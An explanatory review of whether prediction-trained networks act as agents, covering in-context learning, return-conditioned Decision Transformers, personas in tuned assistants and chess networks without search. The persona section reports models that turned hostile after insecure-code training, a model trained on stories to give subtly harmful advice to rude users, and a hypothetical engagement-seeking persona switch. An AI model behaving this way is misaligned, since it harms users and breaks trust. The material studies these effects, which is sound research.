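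The extra training may not matter much, though. Šuppa and Kopčan compared the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, gave to the options, and found that it scored a median of 1.7 points below a decision model built from it. Iqbal and colleagues tested another such pair and found that the decision training made the model 12 points worse on financial sentiment. Ordinary language models have usually also had some tuning after being trained to predict, so GPT-3 remains the cleaner evidence that a model trained only to predict can classify.

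### Learning from examples in the prompt

Few-shot classification needs further explanation, because examples in the prompt improve the answers even though the network's parameters stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. When Brown and colleagues asked GPT-3 to remove random symbols inserted into a word, it succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with many. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

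Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue for recognition. A document usually keeps to one subject and format, so a good predictor has to work out which kind of document it is in. On this account the examples in a prompt are evidence about a hidden task θ, and the prediction averages over the possible tasks:

p(y | x, examples) = Σ p(y | x, θ) × p(θ | examples)

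For instance, the labels in a prompt might mark sentiment or topic. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 20% for sentiment, and each example is three times as likely if the labels mark sentiment as if they mark topic. After three examples, the odds for sentiment rise from 1:4 to 27:4, a probability of 87%.

Xie and colleagues generated an artificial dataset in which each document had a hidden concept. Networks trained to predict the text of these documents learned from examples in the prompt. They also reproduced some oddities of large models, such as doing worse with a few examples than with none. Training on long documents that each have a consistent hidden concept can therefore be enough to produce in-context learning. But the experiment can't show that large models work this way, since the researchers built the hidden concepts into the data.

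The rival account is that the network runs something like gradient descent on the examples during the forward pass. Take the task of predicting y as w × x, from the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error gives

w = 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1

A second step gives 1.5 and a third 1.75, approaching the true value of 2. After one step, the prediction for a new x is 0.1 × Σ yᵢ(xᵢx), a sum of the example answers weighted by how well each example input matches the new one. Attention also computes a sum weighted by how well items match, so a simplified attention layer can carry out this step and a stack of layers can carry out several. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) cites theoretical work by von Oswald, Akyürek and their colleagues showing that suitably built transformers (the type of network behind most language models)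 can implement such algorithms. That makes the account possible, but it doesn't show that training on text produces these algorithms.

The accounts don't exclude each other, because one describes the answer that the network approximates and the other describes a procedure for computing it. Both have trouble explaining some results. In the artificial experiments, LSTMs, an older kind of network that doesn't need attention, also learned from examples, so attention can't be the only way to do it. An ideal Bayesian who treats the examples as independent would ignore their order, as would gradient descent that uses them all at once, but Zhao and colleagues found that reordering the examples could change accuracy by almost 40 points. They also found that on a factual test, GPT-3 repeated one of the four answers in its prompt half the time, when doing so was correct only a quarter of the time, so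 some of what looks like learning from examples is probably copying.

If the gradient account is right, a network trained only to predict has learned to optimise internally, by adjusting a rule to fit the examples in its prompt. This is very different from comparing actions by their results in the world.

### Does classification gain from an agent design?

GPT-3 and CLIP show that a capable classifier does not have to be an agent. Neither selected its own training data, and neither needs a goal beyond the answer to classify. However, Gwern's claim was about performance, and zero-shot models still perform worse than specialist models on many tasks.

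Labelled data is mostly what closes that gap. Šuppa and Kopčan gave several methods the same 500 training labels, plus a validation set, on 13 tasks where Jev trailed the published methods. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B by ordinary gradient descent closed a median of 97% of the distance. These classifiers had better information than Jev about what the annotators meant, but no more agency. Since every method got the same labels, the experiment doesn't test Gwern's point that a learner that picks its own examples needs fewer of them.

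Search helped in the same experiment. Correcting Jev's probabilities with labels closed 23% of the gap, and adding a search over questions raised this to 72%. In each of four rounds, a language model proposed 20 new ways to question Jev, and a program scored them by how well the answers predicted the known labels. This process has an explicit objective and uses explicit search, but it runs before anyone uses the classifier, at a median cost of $1.66. The resulting classifier is a fixed set of questions and a formula for combining the answers, so the search improved it without making it an agent.

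Classification is an easy case for prediction because the task ends once the model outputs a label. In a game, each move changes which moves are available next, so a model that imitates moves has to keep predicting from positions that its own earlier moves helped create.

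## Can a predictor be made to pursue a goal by conditioning it?

A network trained to predict recorded moves in a game will play roughly as well as the people in the recordings, since it reproduces their blunders along with their good moves. Conditioning, which means steering a predictor through its input, can make it play better. If every recording includes the final score, the network can learn which moves go with which scores. A user can then enter a high score, and the network will predict the moves that go with it.

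### Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer this way on recorded video games and simulated robots. They labelled each step of a recorded run with its return-to-go, which is the total reward from that step to the end:

R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

A run then becomes a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

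The return-to-go at each move is the total score from that move to the end of the run. If three moves earn 0, 2 and 3 points, the returns-to-go are 5, 5 and 3. A program can only calculate these after the run ends, so during training the network is given this total alongside each move from a finished run. It learns to predict the action from the last few steps of the sequence.

In a live game nobody knows the future score, so the user supplies the one they want.

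1. The user enters the starting state and a target return, say 5.
2. The network predicts an action, and the program carries it out.
3. The program subtracts the reward from the target, adds the new state to the input and returns to step 2. After a move that earns 2 points, the target is 3.

The program never compares two actions or looks ahead, but it can do much better than the recordings it learned from. In one test, an agent passes through three rooms and is rewarded for reaching the door in the last room only if it picked up a key in the first. Random moves succeed 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 random runs, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time when given success as its target, while plain imitation of the same runs succeeded 1.6% of the time. CQL, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the value of each action, reached 13.3%.

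Imitating only the successful runs worked just as well, at 95.1%, so most of the gain in this task came from knowing which runs had succeeded. On Atari video games, where the researchers used only 1% of the available data, discarding the weaker runs hurt performance. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, Decision Transformer scored 267.5 at Breakout, while imitating the best tenth of the data scored 28.5. A network can apparently still learn something about the game from bad runs. At Qbert, however, Decision Transformer scored 15.4 and CQL scored 104.2.

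A predictor can be conditioned on a goal or on several returns instead of a single score. *RvS* (2021) also covers networks that learn from runs labelled with a goal, so that a user can ask for a particular outcome. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) conditions on several returns at once, for tasks with more than one objective.

Decision Transformer therefore uses no programmed search at run time, but it still depends on an explicit objective, because someone had to write the rule that scored the recorded runs.

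### Why asking for 10 can earn 1

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to write down what such a network learns. With unlimited data, its probability of taking action a in state s, given a desired return R, is

p(a | s, R) = p(a | s) × p(R | s, a) / p(R | s)

The first factor is the probability that the recorded players took the action. The fraction raises that probability if the action led to R more often than the players' actions generally did. A textbook agent would instead take the action with the highest expected return, which averages over the action's good and bad results.

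Suppose a safe action always pays 5, and a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The recorded players chose each half the time. If the user asks for 10, then

p(gamble | 10) = 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1

When the user asks for a return of 10, the network always gambles and earns 1 on average, although it could have earned 5 every time. It gambles because every recording that ended with 10 contains a gamble. The failed gambles are in the data too, but they are labelled with a return of 0, so they don't affect what the network does when asked for 10.

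Asking for 5 would fix this case, provided the user knows that 5 is the best achievable average. In other cases no target works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct one in which two actions each give a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose the good action gives 1 in 90% of games and the bad action in 10%, but the recorded players took the good action only 10% of the time. Wins are then equally common after both actions in the recorded games (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1), so a network conditioned on 1 picks each action half the time and wins 50% of its games. Always taking the good action would win 90%. Conditioning the network on 0 would make it win even less often.

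Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found the same failure in practice. In their gambling task, a safe action always gave a reward of 1, but Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 even with its best target return. On a version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, increasing the training data from 250,000 to 5 million frames did not change its performance.

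### When conditioning works

Paster and colleagues proved that a conditioned predictor can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a run reached the goal gives no information about the chance events in that run. This condition holds in tasks without chance events, where the same actions always give the same result, but not in the gamble, where a return of 10 means that the gamble paid off. They point out that most earlier tests used Atari games and simulated robots, which involve little or no chance, so the problem was easy to miss.

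Brandfonbrener and colleagues put a limit on how far the average return can fall below the target:

shortfall ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, H is the number of steps, and α is the share of recorded runs that achieved the target return, taken from the starting state where that share is smallest. The formula assumes that the program lowers the target as rewards come in, as Decision Transformer does. If ε is zero and some runs from every starting state achieved the target, the shortfall is zero.

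That result assumes unlimited data. With limited data, high returns may be too rare to learn from, even when the environment has no randomness. In one of their examples, the number of runs needed grows as 10^(H/2), where H is the number of steps in the task. For 20 steps, that is 10 billion. They also built a navigation task with a reward of 1 inside a goal region and −1 in a ring around it. Random walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so hardly any had a positive total, and the return-conditioned networks never learned to achieve a positive total.

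Return conditioning is also poor at combining parts of different runs, which researchers call stitching. Suppose all the recordings that start at A pass through a junction and then take a wrong turn, while others start at B, pass through the same junction and reach a prize. Together, they contain a route from A to the prize. But no recording that starts at A ends with the prize, so the network has no example of what to do at A when asked for the prize. Dynamic programming handles this easily because it works backwards from later states to earlier ones, like the backing-up step in tree search. It would first find that the junction is valuable and then that A is too. Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that return conditioning cannot stitch in general, even with unlimited data. In mazes that required stitching, methods based on dynamic programming did much better. However, they were less stable,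 and conditioning could beat them when the data consisted of a few good demonstrations.

Paster and colleagues propose a fix called ESPER, which replaces each run's actual return with the average return of similar runs. In the example above, every gamble would get a return of 1 and every safe choice a return of 5, so asking for 5 would select the safe action, and no run would have a return of 10. To group the runs, one network gives each a cluster label, and a second uses the label to help predict the next state. The first network's loss rises when the label improves this prediction, because the label must then contain information about luck, and falls when the label helps predict the player's actions. ESPER scored the maximum of 1.0 on the gambling task, and on the game 2048 it raised the best score from 0.57 to 0.81.

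*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still calls stitching "the central limitation" of this approach and covers variants designed to deal with it, including QDT, which uses dynamic programming to relabel the recorded returns. ESPER and QDT therefore bring back part of what conditioning was supposed to avoid. ESPER averages over possible outcomes, as the expected-utility formula does, and QDT works out values backwards. They do this while preparing the training data, so the finished network can act without either calculation.

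### Characters with goals

Ordinary text isn't labelled with a return, but it contains plenty of clues about who wrote it and why. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) notes that people write documents to achieve something. A model sees only the text, but it can predict the text better if it infers what kind of person is writing and what they want. This is the same reasoning as in the hidden-task account of learning from examples, with the writer in place of the task. For example, a letter that opens by describing a leaking roof probably comes from a tenant who wants repairs, so it is likely to go on to ask for them. Andreas argues that the model's representation of the writer's goal then shapes the text it produces, much as a person's intention shapes what they write.

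In the same year the pseudonymous writer janus called such a model a simulator and compared it to the laws of physics, which apply to both people and rocks even though only people have goals. By analogy, the goals belong to the simulated characters, not to the model. A simulator therefore differs from a program trained to win. If AlphaZero, a game-playing program, took over a beginner's chess position, it would play the strongest moves it could find, while a good predictor would keep playing like a beginner.

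Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the idea to chatbots. A developer's prompt describes a helpful assistant, and the model produces what that character would say. The rest of the conversation adds to the description or overrides it. The training data supplies many other characters, from novels, screenplays and interviews. Because the love triangle is a familiar plot, the right conversation can lead a chatbot to play the rejected lover.

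On all three accounts, a character can have a goal without the model doing anything to make the character succeed. If a detective in a story is about to catch a thief, the thief will probably fail in the continuation, however clever the plan. The gambling problem may also carry over. Most of the risks described in memoirs of self-made millionaires succeeded, so a model that continues one of these memoirs might have its narrator take risks that ruin most people who take them.

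### Do assistants still work this way?

These accounts fit base models best. Developers then tune a model on example conversations and rewards until it behaves as an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the tuned model still works in mostly the same way. Their essay, written for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposes that prediction training teaches a model to simulate many personas and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. It also describes a variant of the theory in which the Assistant is a mixture of many speakers.

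Some of the best evidence comes from training that has unexpectedly broad effects. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. If the prompts in training explicitly asked for insecure code, this didn't happen. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by asking what sort of character would give each reply. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious, and a malicious programmer is 50 times as likely as a helpful one to write insecure code that nobody requested. Two examples raise the odds from 1:99 to 2,500:99, a probability of 96%. If the user asked for the code, both kinds of programmer would write it and the probability stays at 1%. (The numbers are only an illustration, and real training need not follow Bayes' rule this closely.)

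Studies of model internals also suggest that tuning reuses representations learned from prediction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions in OLMo-3's activations that correspond to character traits after 0.22% of its prediction training. Adding these directions to the activations of the tuned version still changed its behaviour. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes could read emotional content from base models as accurately as from tuned ones. These results are weaker evidence about where an assistant's goals come from, because a goal that tuning created from scratch could also use existing representations.

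An early version of Anthropic's assistant sometimes talked like a hostile AI. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated which training texts had contributed most to these replies. In two of the examples, nearly all the most influential texts were articles about the dangers of powerful AI. This result is consistent with role play, though the researchers caution that many mechanisms could produce it.

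*Story Imprinting* (2026) is a more direct test, because its researchers wrote the characters themselves. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations in which the user insulted it, and never when the user was polite. When the researchers left those 100 stories out of the training, the model gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time. In an experiment on another model, a character gave good advice about spreadsheets, but their body language hinted that they disliked them. After training on these stories, the model chose spreadsheet tasks less often. So training on stories can give an assistant a preference without any reward for acting on it.

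*Story Imprinting* also gave different habits to different characters. In one set of stories, when someone tells a character not to do something, helpful characters start talking about bees and dismissive characters talk about crows. The trained assistant picked up the bee habit more often. When a prompt told it to be dismissive, it picked up more from the dismissive characters. These results look like strong support for personas, but the paper also raises a possible conflict with the persona selection model, because all the characters were human and a story about someone else isn't obviously evidence about what the Assistant is like.

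Other results suggest that tuned models are no longer plain predictors. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models tuned with human feedback predicted text consistently worse than their base models, even when the researchers retrained them to predict. Conditioning alone could explain the gap before retraining, since a model conditioned to expect an assistant would do worse on other text, but it less easily explains why the gap remained afterwards.

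Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip. Heads meant that the model would have to solve a dice problem, and tails that it would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the more agreeable task, while its base model gave each side about 50%. The user was reporting the flip, so a model that simulated a fair coin and applied the Assistant's preferences only to the Assistant's own lines should have stayed near 50%. Tuning may have taught the model to predict stories that go well for the Assistant, but even then the Assistant's preferences would be affecting more than the Assistant's behaviour.

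Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a tuned model's behaviour its persona explains. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it has alien goals and plays the Assistant only while that is useful. They also describe an intermediate case, in which training for user engagement teaches the model to switch to whichever persona keeps the user talking. The system as a whole would then be searching for personas that increase engagement, even if none of the personas wanted engagement.

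### What conditioning cannot supply

In the formula for return conditioning, the fraction multiplies the probability that the recorded players would take an action. If they never took it, the product is zero whatever return the user asks for. If no run achieved the requested return, the formula is undefined and the network has to extrapolate. Chen and colleagues found that this sometimes works, as in the Atari game Seaquest, where they could ask for returns above the best in the training data. But the network scored about 2.5 there, on a scale where a professional gets 100, so this was an improvement on very weak play. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the best runs in the data fundamentally limit the method.

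Conditioning cannot explain systems that learned without anyone to imitate. Marks and colleagues note that networks that started from random parameters and trained on rewards have reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without any human games. These networks had learned no human personas that conditioning could select.

It is still unclear how much a language model learns in this way after its prediction training. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original data, and another in which small models trained on hard chess puzzles appeared to gain abilities that their base versions lacked. Developers greatly increased this kind of training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues had not noticed personas becoming a worse guide to assistants' behaviour over that period. However, they expect that enough such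 training could produce goals that don't come from any persona.

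## How strong is chess play without search at run time?

A predictor can't do much better than the best play in its training data, so one way to strengthen it is to add better play. In chess, this can come from engines, which search through possible continuations before they move. An engine can score every move in millions of positions, and a network can learn to predict the scores. This is amortised planning on a large scale. Memorising the scores is not enough, because nearly every new game soon reaches positions that are not in any training set.

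### Fifteen billion scored moves

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games on Lichess, a chess website. For each legal move in each position, they gave the engine Stockfish 16 a twentieth of a second to estimate the chance of winning. Scoring all 15.3 billion moves would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They released the data as a benchmark called ChessBench.

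Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers turned c centipawns into a win percentage with the formula

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × c))

so an even position counts as 50% and an extra pawn as 59%. They divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained transformers to predict the right bin from a text description of the position and a move. The loss closely resembles the one for next-token prediction, with bins in place of tokens. The largest network had 270 million parameters.

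To choose a move, a program does the following:

1. It lists the legal moves, of which there are usually about 30.
2. It runs the network once for each move, which gives a probability for every bin.
3. It averages over the bins to get each move's expected win percentage.
4. It plays the move with the highest one.

The largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required it to find the whole winning sequence. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so what the network learned carries over to new positions. But in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, a 9-million-parameter version was about 500 rating points weaker than in ordinary chess.

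### One network, two ratings

In fast games on Lichess, the largest network earned a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level on that site, but only 2299 against other programs. These are Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If one player is rated d points above another, their expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

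A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%. This network's two ratings differ by 596 points, a gap that would give an expected score of 97%.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. First, programs play on in lost games that humans would resign, and the network sometimes failed to finish off games it was winning. Second, few people on Lichess play against programs, so the ratings of humans and programs may not be on the same scale. Third, a chess master noticed occasional tactical mistakes in the network's games, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a more recent chess network, still describes such mistakes as a weakness of playing without search.

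Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for these networks. They point out that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested the networks in slow games. The ratings from different studies are also not fully independent, because Ruoss and colleagues fixed the scale of their tournament by setting their largest network to 2299, and later studies set their own scales from that number. Rating differences within a tournament are therefore more informative than the absolute ratings.

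### What 400 simulations add

The same study measured how much two other programs lose without their search. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on it, each use a network with two outputs. One is a policy that gives each legal move a probability, and the other is a value that estimates the result of the game. Their search, Monte Carlo tree search, adds positions to a tree through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and keeps choosing the move with the highest

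Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the policy's probability for it, n is how many simulations have tried it, N is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. When the program reaches a new position, it uses the network to estimate that position's value and updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, it plays the move it tried most often.

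The second term directs simulations to plausible moves that have been tried few times. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. One move has an average of 0.55, a probability of 0.6 and 80 tries, so it scores 0.62. Another has an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.2 and 4 tries, so it scores 0.90. The next simulation therefore takes the second move.

Without search, a program can play the move to which its policy assigns the highest probability, or it can evaluate the position after each legal move and play the move that leads to the best value.

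| System | How it chooses a move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | One run of the network | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | Scores every legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | One run of the network | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | Scores every legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
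| Ruoss and colleagues, 270M | Scores every legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | Searches 0.05 seconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Adding search to Leela's value network raised its rating from 2418 to 2858. That 440-point gap gives the version with search an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−440/400)), or about 93%, against the version without it. The equivalent figure for AlphaZero is 94%. These are the cleanest comparisons in the table because the network is the same with and without search. On the researchers' hardware, Leela took 116 milliseconds per move with 400 simulations and 117 without them, because the version without search evaluated the legal moves one at a time. AlphaZero took 293 milliseconds with search and 127 without.

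Puzzle scores understate the gap between playing with search and playing without it. The 270-million-parameter network solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but their ratings imply that AlphaZero would score 73% in games between them. The network's expected score against the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data is only 9%.

### What "without search" leaves in

The network's training data came from a chess engine that uses search, so these results can't show that a system could learn to play this well from data produced without search. The same is true of AlphaZero and Leela. They learned without human games, but they used search to play the games they learned from, and their policy networks learned to predict the moves the search chose. The improved network then made the next round of searches stronger. A policy network trained this way contains the results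 of a great deal of planning, even when it plays without search.

Ruoss and colleagues' program also does a small search. It lists the legal moves, uses a network to estimate the expected win percentage of each, and plays the move with the highest estimate. This is the textbook agent's rule applied one move deep. The win percentage is an explicit objective that the program uses at run time. The program also supplies the rules of chess. When the researchers let the network choose from all 1,968 possible moves in their notation, at least 89% of its choices were illegal, because its training had never included scores for illegal moves.

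Training a network to name Stockfish's best move directly removes the run-time objective. Ruoss and colleagues compared this approach with training a network to score moves, using networks of 9 million parameters and a million games. The network that scored moves solved 83.3% of puzzles, and the one that named the best move solved 65.7%. The move-scoring network had more training data, because every position provides about 30 scored moves but only one best move. When both kinds of network had 40 million examples, the one that scored moves was still ahead by 252 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 81% against the other.

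They suspected that imitation did worse because a best-move label doesn't show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost the game. They expected training on the engine's preferences over all the moves to largely close the gap.

Later results from Leela support this guess. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer to predict who won and how Leela's search had divided its simulations among the moves. Playing the policy's top-ranked move after a single run of the network gave a rating of 2374, and scoring every legal move gave 2466. That gap gives the scoring version an expected score of 63% against the policy, well below the 81% in the earlier experiment, though the two studies differ in many other ways. The policy rated 75 points above Ruoss and colleagues' best network, and each rating has a margin of error of about 37 points. So a network can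 play strong chess with no scoring rule or search around it at run time, provided that it learned from a program that had both.

### Winning positions that it failed to win

Ruoss and colleagues' program was weakest when it was far ahead. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, and the researchers converted every forced mate to a win percentage of 100. A mate in three and a mate in five therefore had the same label. In very strong positions, several ordinary moves could also fall into the top win-percentage bin.

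The program had no memory of its earlier moves, so it could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move and then switch back. In one game it passed over a mate in three for a move that led to mate in five, and nothing ensured that it would continue with that plan. Each extra move also gave it another chance to make a mistake, and it sometimes drew or lost.

This can happen even when the scores are correct. If ten moves all keep a certain win, all ten should score 100%, so the scores do not favour the one that ends the game. An engine that counts the moves to mate can choose the shortest mate.

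As a workaround, the program used a search-based chess engine, Stockfish, during play, but only in positions that were already overwhelmingly winning. When the network gave each of its top five moves a win percentage above 99%, the program checked this with Stockfish and then played whichever of the five Stockfish rated highest. The network's input was only the current position, so it couldn't detect whether a move would make a position occur for the third time, which allows a draw. The program therefore reset the score of any such move to 50%.

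### More layers and longer combinations

A network could conceivably do some searching inside itself, with later layers extending lines of play that earlier layers had begun. More layers might then allow a deeper search. Ruoss and colleagues tested networks with different numbers of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same:

| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
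| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

Networks with eight layers did much better than those with two or four, but there was no further gain beyond 16. These results are hard to interpret because a deeper network has to be narrower when the number of parameters is fixed, and because the poor result for four layers suggests that the training was uneven. The experiment shows that some depth is useful, but not what the layers do. Evidence of look-ahead inside Leela's network has to come from studying its activations.

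Miłosz and colleagues measured how well Leela's transformer finds forced checkmates of different lengths without search. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer mates give more opportunities for error, and their first moves also appear harder to find. A mate in five becomes a mate in four after one correct move, so if the puzzle sets are otherwise comparable, the network finds the first move of a mate in five only about 75% of the time (58.0 / 77.2), against 94% for a mate in three. An engine with enough time to check the opponent's replies would find all of them.

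### Stronger networks since 2024

The 2024 ratings are no longer the best for play without search. Leela's transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a token and adapts its attention to how chess pieces move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reported that an earlier version was rated 2347 when using its policy and 2385 when scoring every move. The 2026 version reached 2374 and 2466. Its policy needs 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move, while Ruoss and colleagues' largest network needs about 427 billion.

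A network can also correctly judge positions that a search misjudges. Monroe and Chalmers describe a position in which Leela was losing but could build a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the opponent can't break through. A transformer assigned a probability of 92.8% to the only move that held the draw, and predicted a draw as the likely result. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated the other side as far ahead. Its evaluation stayed high for over 100 moves, but the game was drawn. Search examines the consequences of moves up to some point, then depends on an evaluation that can be wrong.

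The best engines still combine a network with search. Putting the new transformer into the full Leela engine added over 100 Elo points, and versions with it beat Stockfish in several tournaments. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a computer-chess rating list that had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444 in April 2026. Networks without search are rated on a different scale, so subtracting their ratings from these would not show how much search adds.

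### Training a network to play alone

Training a network to imitate search may not be the best way to prepare it to play without search. A move that is good if the player can calculate the follow-up may be a poor choice for a network that will miss the follow-up. The network also reaches different positions from those in its training games, because the engine that played those games was stronger. Miłosz and colleagues therefore took Leela's transformer and trained it further by having it play against itself, with no tree search in training or in play. Training made a move more likely if the network's estimate of its winning chances rose after the move. They added a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network rated as promising, so that the network would keep trying them during training.

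The gains were small. After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. The best rating gain among the versions tested was about 17 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of just over 52%. Some of that gain is probably luck, since it was the highest of many results.

Most of the newly solved positions had been near misses. The further training corrected about 41% of the errors where the original network had given the right move a probability above 30%, but none of the 390 where that probability had been below 5%. The method could only reward moves that it tried, so it mostly reordered moves to which the network already gave a reasonable probability.

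The researchers also trained the same network directly on puzzle solutions. Its puzzle accuracy rose to 96.8%, but its rating fell by 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games to the original. A network can therefore get better at finding winning combinations while getting much worse at playing whole games, which is a strong reason not to use puzzle scores alone to measure planning ability.

The experiment doesn't show how strong a network could become if search had never contributed to its training. Training started with a network that had learned from Leela's search, and the penalty also encouraged staying close to that network's choice of moves.

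### Language models at chess

The networks in the sections above learned from an engine's labels or from games the engine played. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) distinguishes networks trained on an engine's scores from self-supervised ones, which see only the moves of recorded games. Self-supervised networks are a better test of what prediction alone can achieve, but they play less well.

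In an early attempt, *The Chess Transformer* (Noever, Ciolino and Kalin, 2020) trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to continue the text of 2.8 million recorded games. The model produced recognisable openings but played worse later in the game. About 10% of its moves were illegal, and a program had to filter them out.

Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a much larger language model trained to predict text and then given some tuning to follow instructions. Given the moves so far in standard chess notation, it earned a rating of 1755 against programs and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. That is respectable for a model not built for chess, but its rating implies it would score only about 4% against the 270-million-parameter network. People look ahead when they play, so even the games in its training text were partly the product of search.

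Predicting human moves is a different skill from winning. Monroe and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 correctly predicted 53.7% of human moves in a set of fast games, while their own Maia-3, a network trained on human games and conditioned on both players' ratings, predicted 57.1%. Search makes a large difference to winning, but it raised the prediction accuracy of Allie, an earlier network of the same type, only from 55.7% to 55.9%.

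Newer general-purpose models did not necessarily play better. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 language models by having them choose actions in a conversation, such as looking at the board or making a move. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in writing, was rated only 758 Elo against engines at its low reasoning setting. This rating is not directly comparable with GPT-3.5's 1755 because the opponents and format differed. Continuing a game in standard notation closely matches the text models are trained on, whereas the conversational format also tests whether they can follow the protocol.

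In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported that no language model was known to have reached competition-level chess by reasoning in words. It named o3 as the best reasoning model at chess, based on a 2025 exhibition. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash already led the chess rankings on Kaggle's Game Arena, a platform that tests AI models on games, by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*. Language models have improved quickly since the exhibition, so o3's rating is a poor guide to how well the strongest models play now.

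A language model can also play chess well by using a chess network. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes Queen, a model from Princeton that chooses a move and explains it in English. Queen passes the board representation from Leela's network to a small language model. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) reports the paper's ratings of 2697 for Queen and 2987 for Leela's network by itself. Without that network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Queen's strength at chess therefore comes almost entirely from Leela's network, which learned from search.

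## Do game-playing networks learn to search internally?

Leela's network learned from positions in which a search had already picked out the good moves. It may have learned only to recognise the kind of move that a search tends to choose, or it may do some searching itself between its first and last layers. To find out, researchers have studied the network's activations, and have also studied a much smaller network that learned to push boxes around a maze without training on a search's choices.

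### What would count as search

Suppose a chess player is thinking of giving up a knight. A player who searches pictures the position after the opponent takes it, judges that position, does the same for other moves and other replies, and drops the idea if one of the replies refutes it. A network that searches should do something equivalent:

1. Its activations contain information about later positions or moves, and changing that information changes the move it picks.
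2. It computes how good those later positions are.
3. It does this for several lines of play, and the results decide between them.
4. When a line turns out badly, it drops that line for another.

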